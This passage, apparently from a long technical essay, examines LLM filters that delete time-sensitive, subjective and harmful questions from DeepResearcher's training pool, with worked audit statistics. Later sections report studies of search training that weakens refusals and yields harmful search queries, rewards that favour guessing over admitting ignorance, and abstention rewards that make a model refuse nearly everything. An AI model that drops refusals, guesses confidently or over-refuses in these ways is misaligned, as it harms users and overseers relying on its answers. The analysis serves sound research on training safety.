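| Hateful, about Christians | 0.970 (Mistral moderation) | 0.588 (GPT-4o and Perspective) |
| Hateful, with the most severe anti-Black slur | 1.0 (Mistral moderation and Claude) | 0.810 (Perspective) |
| Positive, about "alt-right members" | 0.957 (Mistral moderation) | 0.000 (GPT-4o) |

The seven systems gave sentences about sexual orientation an average score of 0.822 and those about race 0.786. Sentences about education level averaged 0.557, and those about interest groups, such as animal rights activists, 0.500. The systems agreed fairly well on the worst slurs, but the standard deviation of their scores was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

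These gaps partly reflect different scales. OpenAI's moderation service appears to flag anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.63, so a score of 0.5 would be flagged by OpenAI's but not by Mistral's. A gap between two scores is therefore weaker evidence than a difference in what the systems flag. Fasching and Lelkes also compared what each system flagged, except for Perspective, which gives only scores. The score at which a given chat model called a sentence hateful varied from group to group. Claude and GPT-4o flagged nearly everything that contained certain slurs, whatever the score.

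The positive sentences are closer to what a quiz filter has to label, because most quiz questions about hateful groups aren't hateful. Mistral's moderation service scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Mistral's service apparently responded to the name of the group, and OpenAI's to the tone of the sentence. Mistral's high score is defensible, since praise for the Klan is arguably hateful. But a filter that responds to the name alone would also delete "Which secret society did Confederate veterans found in Pulaski, Tennessee?", which is a factual question about American history.

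The systems also gave different scores to friendly sentences containing slurs, such as a statement that uses a slur to name a group and calls all its members great people. For sentences with slurs against Black people, Claude gave scores from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service gave scores from 0.018 to 0.142.

Artificial sentences make comparison easier, but few people write like that. Two other studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to templates. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that signs of a speaker's linguistic identity could change whether a model labelled text as hateful. How often this happened varied by ethnicity, and larger models were more consistent. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over the same web pages and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. A list of banned words removed 4.2% of mentions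 of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, while Perspective, another harm filter, removed about 0.1% of each.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. Their figures support this for the word list and for most of the toxicity classifiers. Two other filters, which kept pages resembling Wikipedia or widely shared web text, removed more mentions of men.

### Why a developer might delete them anyway

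The strongest reason to delete dangerous questions is that DeepResearcher gives no reward for a refusal. Suppose that, on the question about household cleaners and poisonous gas, 14 of the 16 attempts refuse and two give the reference answer. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal −0.38, so training pushes the model towards answering. Deleting the question prevents this. It also removes a chance to practise refusing, but under this reward the practice would only have taught the model to stop refusing.

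Another reason to filter out harmful questions is that the dataset may be published. The developer is then publicly associated with every question and reference answer in it, and an answer could itself contain usable instructions for causing harm. This matters less for DeepResearcher, which took its questions from datasets that were already public, than for a team that collects questions from chatbot users, some of whom will have asked for help with crimes.

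Developers may also worry about liability if a model trained on such material later helps somebody do harm. It would be hard to trace an injury to one question among 80,000. But a company's lawyers may well prefer deletion even when the risk is remote, because DeepResearcher needed only about a tenth of its questions and could lose a few hundred with no noticeable effect.

All of these reasons apply mainly to requests for help to do harm, so they give a developer little reason to delete the questions about Princip, strychnine in a novel or the Arabic origin of a slur. A prompt that defined a harmful question as one that "asks for practical help to injure someone or commit a crime" would address most of the reasons for deletion and keep all three questions. A developer who also wanted to keep slurs out of a public dataset could add a separate label for offensive answers and give the filter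 model the reference answer, so that it no longer had to guess the answer.

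## Measuring the filter's errors

A filter can label 99% of questions correctly and still be wrong about most of the ones it deletes. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 questions are harmful, a base rate of 0.2%, and that a filter catches 95% of them while flagging 1% of the good ones. It removes 190 harmful questions and 998 of the 99,800 good ones. Its accuracy is 99.0%, but its precision is 190 ÷ 1,188, or 16%, so about five of every six deletions are false removals.

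Better recall would barely improve precision, which would rise only to 16.7% even if the filter caught all 200 harmful questions. Halving the false-flag rate (the share of suitable questions that the filter flags) from 1% to 0.5% would raise precision to 27.6%, but the rate would have to fall to about 0.19% for half the deletions to be right. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where models estimate how much of what users see breaks the site's rules. When 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-flag rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of the flags wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false flags.

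### A good score on an untypical sample

*When Benchmarks Age* shows why it is risky to rely on a published test for a filter's precision. Three researchers checked the paper's labeller, Qwen2.5-14B, on 150 questions. The published scores are a recall of 1.0, an F1 of 0.909 and an accuracy of 0.9, which are enough to estimate how many questions it labelled correctly and incorrectly.

The model's recall was 1.0, so it caught every question it should have flagged, and all its errors (10% of 150, or 15 questions) were false flags. When recall is 1, precision equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1), which here is 0.833. One in six flags was therefore false, so the model flagged 90 questions in total.

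| | Time-sensitive | Stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 150 |

Half of the questions in the sample were time-sensitive, and the model wrongly flagged 20% of the stable ones. But it flagged only 251 of the 11,313 questions in TriviaQA (2.22%). At a false-flag rate of 20%, it would have flagged more than 2,200 of them even if none were time-sensitive. The stable questions in the sample must therefore have been much harder to label than typical TriviaQA questions.

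The reconstructed counts aren't exact. They give a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, while *When Benchmarks Age* reports 0.834, perhaps because the published scores are averages over the three researchers. But a discrepancy this small can't explain the gap between 20% and 2%.

Including many time-sensitive questions was sensible, since three or four would be too few to estimate recall reliably, but the resulting 83% precision doesn't apply to TriviaQA. If the model's false-flag rate on TriviaQA was 1%, about 112 of the 251 flags were wrong and precision was 55%. If the rate was 0.2%, precision was 91%. The check on 150 questions was too small to distinguish between these rates.

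The 100% recall is also uncertain, because a model that catches 96% of time-sensitive questions would catch all 75 about one time in twenty. The researchers searched for the number of votes and the amount of randomness that gave the best accuracy, and they report the same 90% and 100% for the best setting. If they used the same 150 questions for the search and the check, both scores are somewhat inflated.

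*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) considers using an audit of 288 items to correct scores on 300 others. The main problem is that the correction depends on the two sets being alike. Auditing more items of the same kind would narrow the uncertainty but would not remove that dependence.

### Auditing both piles

A developer can avoid that assumption by having people label one random sample of the questions the filter removed and another of those it kept. Zheng and colleagues report no such audit, but it takes about a day's work. In this invented example, the filter removed 8,000 of 100,000 questions.

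| Pile | Questions | Audited | Unsuitable in the sample | Estimated unsuitable in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 8,000 | 400 | 300 (75%) | 6,000 |
| Kept | 92,000 | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 920 |

The removed sample gives the precision directly, 75%, which implies about 2,000 false removals. Recall needs both samples:

recall = 6,000 ÷ (6,000 + 920) ≈ 87%

The estimated base rate is 6.9%, and the filter has flagged about 2.1% of the suitable questions.

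The recall estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 10 missed questions in a sample of 1,000 kept ones. The true share of missed questions in the kept pile could plausibly be from 0.54% to 1.83% (a 95% interval), or about 500 to 1,680 questions, which would put recall between 78% and 92%. The removed sample adds much less uncertainty. Precision could plausibly be from 71% to 79%, but this moves recall only between 86% and 87%.

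The kept pile needs the larger sample because it is big and missed questions are rare. Each question audited from the removed pile represents 20 questions, while each one audited from the kept pile represents 92, so finding one more missed question adds 92 to the estimated number of missed questions. If the developer had audited 1,000 removed questions and only 400 kept ones, and found four missed questions, the range for recall would have been 72% to 94%. Auditing 4,000 kept questions and finding 40 missed ones would narrow the range to 83% to 90%, but would take 22 hours at 20 seconds per question.

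Reviewers' mistakes also matter more in the kept pile. If they wrongly mark 0.5% of suitable questions as unsuitable, about five of the ten apparent misses are false, and the recall estimate should be 93% instead of 87%. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss, which takes a few minutes when there are only ten. People often disagree on subjective questions, so a third opinion may not settle the matter, and it is more honest to report a range. The two samples should also be shuffled together so that reviewers don't know which questions the filter deleted and can't defer to it.

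The filter's overall precision can be high even if one of its labels is often wrong. Suppose that 7,000 of the 8,000 removed questions were labelled time-sensitive, 900 subjective and 100 harmful. A random sample of 400 would include only about five labelled harmful, far too few to judge that label. The developer could instead audit all 100 in just over half an hour.

### When missed questions are too rare to find

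This audit works badly for the harmful questions in the opening example. The filter missed only 10 of them in a kept pile of almost 99,000, so a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. Finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a true share of up to 0.3%, or about 296 missed questions. The audit therefore couldn't rule out a recall as low as 39%, although the actual recall is 95%.

A low number of flags doesn't mean there is little to flag, either. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges that look for faults in automated transaction systems, describes a case where the judge flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

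Pinterest's solution is to score each item's risk with a separate model and give riskier items a higher chance of entering the sample. The estimate then weights each sampled item by one divided by that chance. Suppose a developer audits 500 of the 2,000 riskiest kept questions and 500 of the other 97,000. A question the filter missed counts as four if it is in the first group and 194 if it is in the second. The estimate is correct on average even if the risk scores are poor, because the scores affect only which questions people read. In production, this sampling raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11.

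Favoring high-risk items too strongly can make the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated a population in which 0.5% of items broke a rule. Sampling in proportion to the risk score made the range of uncertainty about 46% narrower than sampling without the score. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the range 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-risk items with very large weights dominated the result.

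### Reusing an audit on another pool

A developer with a second question pool may want to reuse the first audit instead of paying for another. A standard formula from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, gives the base rate of the new pool:

base rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (recall − false-flag rate)

If the audited filter flags 4% of the new pool, the base rate is (4% − 2.1%) ÷ (87% − 2.1%), or about 2.2%. Fewer than half of the flags are correct, compared with three-quarters in the first pool.

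The result depends heavily on the false-flag rate staying the same. If that rate is 3% in the new pool, the base rate is only 1.2%, and if it is above 4%, the formula gives a negative number. To measure a false-flag rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 suitable questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when recall is not much higher than the false-flag rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

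The same paper describes a second method, which starts from human labels on a random sample of the new pool and uses the filter's labels to adjust for an unlucky sample. Suppose people find that 7% of 1,000 random questions are unsuitable, and the filter flags 9% of those 1,000 but only 8% of the whole pool. The sample then probably contains too many unsuitable questions. The estimate becomes 7% + λ × (8% − 9%), where λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With λ at 0.5, the result is 6.5%. This method needs new human labels for each pool, but it doesn't assume that the filter's error rates stay the same from one pool to the next.

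*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) uses a small human-reviewed sample to correct a model's label totals. The model labelled 3,850 segments of UK police incident logs, and people reviewed 250 of them. The researchers calculated how often reviewers changed each label, relabelled all the segments at those rates, and repeated this 10,000 times with random resamples of the 250. The corrected totals were closer to human judgement, but their ranges were still wide, especially for the less common kinds of vulnerability.

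### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

Researchers also use model labels to compare datasets, but the filter's error rates can differ between datasets, and collecting more questions doesn't correct for this. Suppose 2% of the questions in each of two pools are time-sensitive. The filter catches 95% of them in both, but it wrongly flags 1% of suitable questions in the first pool and 4% in the second, perhaps because the second contains more questions in the present tense. It would flag 2.9% of the first pool and 5.8% of the second. With tens of thousands of questions, this difference would be statistically significant, but it would be wrong to conclude that the second pool has twice the share of time-sensitive questions.

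*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. It used 18 models to redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups with both the human and the model labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. With GPT-4o, 26% of the comparisons that showed no difference with human labels showed one with the model's labels, and 32% of the differences found with human labels disappeared. These models are no longer the best available, and many of the hypotheses were close calls, but errors also occurred when the statistical result looked clear.

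Baumann and colleagues got false discoveries about 10% of the time when they used 100 human labels alone, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Human labels did better partly because small samples rarely detect anything. Completely random labels had a false-discovery rate of only 8%, but they missed 93% of real differences. Statistical corrections reduced false discoveries to the intended level but raised the share of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. It is safer for developers to audit each pool separately before comparing them.

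### Asking the same model again

An audit measures errors but doesn't reduce them. The easiest way to reduce them seems to be to label every question several times and take the majority label, but whether this works depends on the kind of error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) distinguishes random errors, which vary when the same measurement is repeated, from systematic errors, which don't.

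Majority voting makes a model's labels more consistent, but it reduces errors only on questions the model usually labels correctly. If a model gives a question the wrong label 20% of the time, at random, the majority of three votes is wrong 10.4% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. If the model misreads the question and gives the wrong label 80% of the time, the majority of five is wrong 94% of the time.

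Each of Qwen's labels in the 150-question check was already the majority of three votes, yet Qwen seems to have wrongly flagged a fifth of the stable questions. Most of these errors were probably systematic, so more votes would not have fixed them.

### Panels of different models

Different models might at least make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel is approximately:

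effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel had only 2.18 effective votes. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On another dataset, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points.

All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous labels were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. People disagreed at least moderately on two-thirds of the items, so a panel would probably do better on plain quiz questions. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models' votes were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

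Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also studied shared errors, across more than 350 models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice tests, they found that two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

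A filter has only two outcomes, remove or keep, so two models that are both wrong always agree. What matters is how often both are wrong at once. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

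If two models each miss 10% of unsuitable questions and their errors are independent, both will miss the same 1%. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between the errors of models from the same family, at which both would miss 4.2%. For models from different families the average was 0.26, which reduces the shared misses only to 3.3%. Halving each model's miss rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 2.0%. In the study, which measured these correlations using classifiers that read the models' internal activity, shared errors fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with another type of classifier they rose slightly. A developer choosing a second filter model should therefore care more about its accuracy than about which company made it.

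Panels can still be useful when false flags are the main worry. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged fewer acceptable items than a single human reviewer, but their recall was 8 and 14 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher recall than the reviewer but more false flags. A majority vote of three models kept the low false-flag rate, and its recall was only 5 points below the reviewer's. Gemini alone had a better F1 score than the panel, but when violations are rare, the panel's lower number of false flags would probably matter more.

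How much a panel helps also depends on the label. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* compared five judges, including DeepSeek-R1, with human raters of answers in Indian languages. Averaging two judges was enough to match a human rater on whether an answer met checkable requirements. When rating language quality, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did (a correlation of 0.36 in both cases), but their correlation with people was only 0.21. The paper estimates that even an unlimited number of such judges would not match a human rater on language quality. A panel is therefore more likely to improve the time-sensitive label than the subjective one.

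Several models can make the same labelling mistake, as in an example from *How Do I ...?* (Neagu, Messer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 11 models sort students' questions to chatbots into categories from older research. One category, "interface", was meant for questions about using the learning software itself, such as how to change an answer. When a programming student asked to see "the backend API for this wrapper", all 11 models chose "interface", apparently because an API is a kind of programming interface. Judged by how many models agreed, this wrong label would have looked especially reliable.

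### Changing the prompt and reading the reasoning

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning does little about such errors. When Kohli rephrased the instructions for all nine judges, the panel's accuracy went from 72.0% to 72.5% and the number of effective votes barely changed. In the study of social science labels, prompt style explained less than 1% of the predictable variation in wrong conclusions, although any benefit from better accuracy was counted separately. Adding a missing rule is more likely to help. For example, a sentence explaining that "interface" means the learning platform would probably have corrected the error on the API question. But adding a rule may not always work, because Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that model judges often apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt.

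Trying many prompts and keeping the best one also overstates its accuracy. If a developer tests 20 prompts on 150 questions, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 90% and independent errors, the best will score about 94% by luck. The developer should choose the prompt first and then audit it on new questions.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals an obvious mistake, such as treating a dead author as alive. But a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the label is right or that the stated reason produced it. DeepSeek-R1 can write a case for a label fixed in advance, as it did when it wrote training examples for Sreedhar and colleagues.

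A developer can test the model's stated reason for a label by changing the fact it relies on. If the stated reason for labeling "How many books has Stephen King written?" time-sensitive is that King is alive, the developer can substitute Jane Austen. If the label stays the same, it probably didn't depend on King being alive.

Asking for reasoning can also make a panel's errors more alike. When Kohli told the nine judges to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. In an audit, reviewers should label each question before they see the model's reasoning, because they might otherwise accept a wrong label that comes with a fluent argument.

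## What removing questions does to the trained model

Deleting questions makes the remaining ones more likely to appear in training. If training draws evenly from a pool of N questions, each has a 1/N chance of being drawn. After a filter deletes a share r of the pool, N(1 − r) questions remain, so each is 1/(1 − r) times as likely to be drawn as before. If r is 4.7%, that is an increase of about 4.9%.

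Total variation distance measures how far the new mix of questions is from the old one. It equals half the sum of all the changes in probability, with minus signs ignored. The deleted questions lose r between them, and the kept ones gain r, because the probabilities must still add up to 1:

distance = ½ × (r + r) = r

The filter deletes 4.7% of the pool, which limits how much any average over the questions can change. For example, if a question's pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that are correct, the average pass rate can change by at most 4.7 percentage points, whichever questions the filter deletes.

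### How a small deletion can empty a topic

That limit applies to the whole pool, and a single topic can lose a much larger share. In the Quora experiment by Wang and colleagues, Gemini flagged about 4.7% of 40,000 questions as harmful. If a filter deleted that share of the pool, and half of the deletions fell in a topic that makes up 3% of it, such as the history of terrorism, that topic would lose about 78% of its questions.

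| | The topic | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before filtering | 1,200 | 38,800 | 40,000 |
| Deleted | 940 | 940 | 1,880 |
| Kept | 260 | 37,860 | 38,120 |
| Share deleted | 78.3% | 2.4% | 4.7% |

The topic's share of the pool drops from 3% to 0.7%. A training run as long as DeepResearcher's, with 8,704 questions, would include about 59 questions on it instead of 261. In general, the share of a topic that disappears is:

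topic loss = r × (share of deletions in the topic) ÷ (topic's share of the pool)

Which topics lose questions depends on the filter model's content rules. If the trained model becomes less accurate on one of those topics, its overall test score would barely show it. For example, if the topic makes up 3% of the test and accuracy on it falls by 20 points, the overall score falls by 0.6 points.

Two features of DeepResearcher change this calculation. First, Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of questions from each source dataset, so deleting items from Natural Questions doesn't give more weight to HotpotQA. Only the remaining Natural Questions items become more likely to be selected, each 1.22 times as likely if the filter removed 18% of that dataset. Second, a question on which all 16 attempts score the same produces no advantage, so deleting it changes the mix of questions but not what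 the model learns.

Losing a topic may also matter less here than in ordinary training on text. Reinforcement learning with a search tool mostly teaches a procedure, such as when to search and when to stop, which is much the same for a war as for a football match. Zheng and colleagues report that DeepResearcher answered 72.8% of questions correctly on Bamboogle, a dataset that was not in the training set and whose answers are not all in Wikipedia. The next best system scored 65.6%. This is good evidence that the skill transfers between topics, but much weaker evidence that it transfers between kinds of question, because Bamboogle's questions, like those used in training, have a single factual answer.

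### What other filtering experiments found

Zheng and colleagues did not report training a second model on the unfiltered pool, so readers have to infer the effect of their filter from experiments with other filters. The comparison would take fairly little compute, since DeepResearcher trained for only 34 steps, but it might not detect much of an effect. At the rates in *When Benchmarks Age*, an unfiltered run of that length would include about 27 outdated answers from Natural Questions and nine from TriviaQA. Even if each one taught the model something wrong, the change in an average test score could easily be too small to notice.

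Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a proper comparison in *BOW*. They used GRPO to train models to reason about which words could come next in a text. They had GPT-4.1 mini remove cases where the next word was trivial, such as "of" after "a pair", which left about 45,000 examples. They also trained on the same number of examples chosen at random. Over ten reasoning tests, random selection lowered the average score by 0.26 points for a Qwen model and by 1.08 points for a Llama model.

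The Qwen result shows almost no effect, with five scores lower, three higher and two unchanged. For Llama, seven of the ten scores fell, three of them by more than two points. Shen and colleagues say that the filter is not the main source of their method's gains. Their filter removes examples that are too easy to teach the model anything, much like DeepResearcher's second stage, whereas DeepSeek-R1's three labels target questions with unreliable or unwanted answers. Their control group is worth copying because it separates the effect of choosing examples well from the effect of having fewer of them.

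In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) studied a label closer to the time-sensitive one, but in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from ordinary documents. They rated web pages from 1 (outdated within hours or days) to 5 (completely evergreen) and trained small models on different selections of pages. Models trained only on evergreen pages did better at mathematics and coding. Their score on the mathematics measure was 11.8% higher than with unfiltered text, while a mixture in which 75% of the text was evergreen improved it by 7.8%.

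Requiring evergreen pages probably helps partly because of the kind of page that remains. News and editorials made up 88.9% of the most time-sensitive text, while reference and educational pages made up 84.3% of the evergreen text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the requirement still helped when the filter already required educational content and some reasoning. The tests covered mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so they could not show whether a model got worse at handling facts that change.

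The same study found that strict filters can narrow what a model knows. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, two strict filters based on educational level and type of thinking raised the error measure by 5.8% and 5.4%, while some broader filters lowered it. Keeping only pages with no ties to a particular culture also made MMLU results slightly worse, which Varshney and colleagues attribute to the loss of material on law, social science and regional history. The table above shows the same kind of topic loss at a much smaller scale. The effect is probably weaker for DeepResearcher's filter, because its trained model can look facts up.

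### Removing dangerous documents

Two other experiments removed dangerous material from pretraining. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a team at Anthropic filtered out documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin over chance by about a third. The team found no significant drop in its tests of harmless abilities.

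The Anthropic team also found that the filter with the highest test score wasn't the best one to use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules, had an F1 score of 0.96 on artificial test documents, while a much smaller model trained on labelled examples had 0.94. But when the team added Claude as a second check after the small model, the trained model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than it did with no filtering. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents, and that a prompt doesn't convey a subtle definition of harm well. DeepResearcher also defines harm in a prompt, in a single line.

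*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed documents related to biological threats from training data and found no loss in unrelated abilities. The resulting models still answered dangerous questions well when given a passage that contained the answer. This is a serious limitation for a search model, which can fetch such passages itself. Even a perfect filter on DeepResearcher's questions would not prevent the trained model from finding that information on the web.

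O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as willingness to help with harmful requests. They base this partly on two earlier studies in which models trained on text filtered for toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to manipulate. If they are right, the success of filtering for precise knowledge is poor evidence that filtering with DeepResearcher's harmful label works, because DeepResearcher's training mostly changes how the model behaves rather than what it knows.

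### What the trained model doesn't practise

Deleting questions also removes chances to practise, but keeping them would clearly have helped only with date-checking. DeepResearcher's reward would have trained the model to commit to one opinion on subjective questions and to answer harmful ones, so for those two categories the reward is a bigger problem than the filter.

Checking a page's date helps a model only if an older page might give a different answer. When every question has a fixed answer, an attempt that relies on the first page found usually scores as well as one that looks for a newer page. Looking for a newer page also uses up some of the ten tool calls that DeepResearcher allows. Keeping the time-sensitive questions would reward this extra checking if the reference answers were current, but penalize it if they were outdated, as in the Attorney General example.

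Models don't seem to handle the passage of time well without such practice. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models agreed with people about when an AI assistant in a conversation should look something up again and when it should rely on what it had found earlier. When given the time of each message, no model scored above 65%, and guessing would score 50%. Changing the prompt helped most models only a little, but training aimed at this skill worked much better. The task differs from judging the age of a web page, and these models had not been through DeepResearcher's training. Still, the results suggest that a developer who deletes all the time-sensitive questions shouldn't expect the model to learn the skill anyway.

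DeepResearcher did pick up the related habit of verifying its answers. In one example, the model kept checking after its first search had found the right answer. Zheng and colleagues present this as a behaviour that emerged from training, but they don't measure how often it happens or whether it includes checking dates.

*BOW* is also relevant to whether a model presents several views. Shen and colleagues argue that rewarding a single stored continuation can turn a model's mild preference into a confident justification. Given "The thunderstorm was getting closer, so I rolled up the...", both the original model and one trained with that kind of reward quickly settled on "window", so this example doesn't show that the reward caused it. But a model rewarded for describing the whole range of plausible words was the least likely of those tested to give only one meaning when asked to define an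 ambiguous word. Choosing among meanings is very different from weighing moral arguments, but the result does show that a reward can encourage breadth, which DeepResearcher's word-matching score discourages even on questions that pass the filter.

Training should also gradually favour guessing over declining to answer, because "I don't know" and a wrong guess both score 0, while a lucky guess scores up to 1. Zheng and colleagues do show a case in which the trained model failed to find an answer and said so, and they note that current measures give no credit for this.

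Rewarding a model for admitting that it doesn't know is hard to get right. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) describes a reward for mathematics training in which "I don't know" earns 1 on an unanswerable problem and anything else earns 0. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tested simple versions of such ideas on search models. Adding unanswerable questions to the training led one model to refuse 52.2% of the time, while others answered regardless. A fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing produced a model that refused 99.9% of the time.

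The GRPO formula may explain why such a small reward had such a large effect. If 15 of 16 attempts are wrong and one refuses, the refusal gets an advantage of +3.87 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. Partial credit made no difference to the lone outdated answer about the Attorney General for the same reason. If one of the 15 were right, a refusal with a reward of 0.05 would get an advantage of about −0.06. Early in training, a model has no correct attempts on many questions, so it can learn to refuse before it learns to search.

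### Whether search training weakens refusals

Deleting harmful questions protects a model's refusals only if training on those questions would weaken them. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to search, using HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two of DeepResearcher's four sources. The training did not weaken the models' refusals of ordinary harmful requests. The Qwen model's refusal score went from 91.8 to 92.5 out of 100, and the Llama model's went from 96.2 to 97.1.

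But those refusals were fragile. In tests designed to strain them, the trained models' search queries were up to about 70% less safe than the original models' queries. Even without that strain, the trained Llama model wrote harmful search queries in 57.1% of cases when it could search the web, so a refusal in the final answer doesn't guarantee a harmless search. The models became less safe over 200 training steps as they got better at answering questions. GRPO, the algorithm DeepResearcher uses, generally reduced safety more than the main alternative.

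*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger problem. Giving a model a search tool as much as doubled its rate of harmful answers, and training it only to answer questions correctly raised the rate to as much as three times that of the model without search. Part of the increase comes from the search tool itself. Yang and colleagues' steady refusal scores leave that part out, because all the models they compared before and after could search. The two teams also used different test questions and judges.

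Both teams trained on ordinary factual questions, very few of which could have been harmful. Refusals seem to weaken because the model learns that a search closely matching the request leads to a reward. If so, filtering out questions labelled harmful, as DeepResearcher does, removes one cause of weaker refusals but leaves a more important one in place. The effect may have been small in DeepResearcher, which trained for 34 steps rather than 200, but its seven evaluation datasets don't test refusals, so they can't confirm this.

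### Keeping time-sensitive questions

A developer who wants to keep time-sensitive questions can update their answers. If the developer replaced the stored answers to the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions with the results of the automated search in *When Benchmarks Age*, roughly 10% of those answers would be wrong, compared with somewhere between 15% and 24% if the developer did nothing. The new answers would also start to go out of date immediately.

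Adding a date to a question stops its answer from becoming outdated, but it trains a slightly different skill. "Who was the CEO of Apple in March 2025?" rewards a model for finding the page that matches a date rather than the newest one. The wrong date can also mislead a model. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page and asked about a particular day. In one case, the older version listed an ice hockey player with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one listed him with the Boston Bruins. Each version was labelled with the date it was last edited and the date it was downloaded.

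The researchers swapped the two download dates, which have no bearing on the answer, and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell by between 37.6 and 51.4 points in five open-weight models. Qwen2.5-7B, the model family behind DeepResearcher, lost 40.1 points. Telling the models to ignore the download date didn't solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were barely affected on Wikipedia pages, so stronger models may have largely overcome it. Dated questions could be useful practice for a small model, as long as the training environment doesn't display irrelevant dates next to the text.

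FutureWorld avoids stored answers by rewarding forecasts only after the events have happened. The model gives a probability for each event, and the system saves the whole attempt, including searches, to train on once the outcome is known. The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70% has a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

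Han and colleagues report that three open models became more accurate over successive rounds of training. They also became better calibrated, meaning events they rated 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. Because no old page contains the outcome, the model has to look for recent evidence. Deleting time-sensitive questions removes this practice. The method works only for questions that resolve quickly and whose outcomes a program can collect. It would not help with a question about who holds an office today.

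### Keeping subjective and harmful questions

Subjective questions need a reward that doesn't depend on one stored answer. One option is a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do. For "Is it wrong to eat meat?", a judge model could give points for explaining the main arguments on each side and for getting the facts right.

In *SQUARE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of this idea, building a Korean dataset of 49,000 sensitive questions with acceptable and unacceptable answers. Their filter removed objective questions and kept subjective ones, the reverse of DeepResearcher's. One acceptable answer to "Is Messi the greatest soccer player of all time?" is that he had won the most Ballon d'Or awards as of 2022. An answer that respects the range of opinions is also acceptable, but a flat refusal to answer is not. The team trained a classifier on these labels and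 used it to choose among the answers each of two language models generated. This raised the share of acceptable answers by about 25% for one model and 16% for the other.

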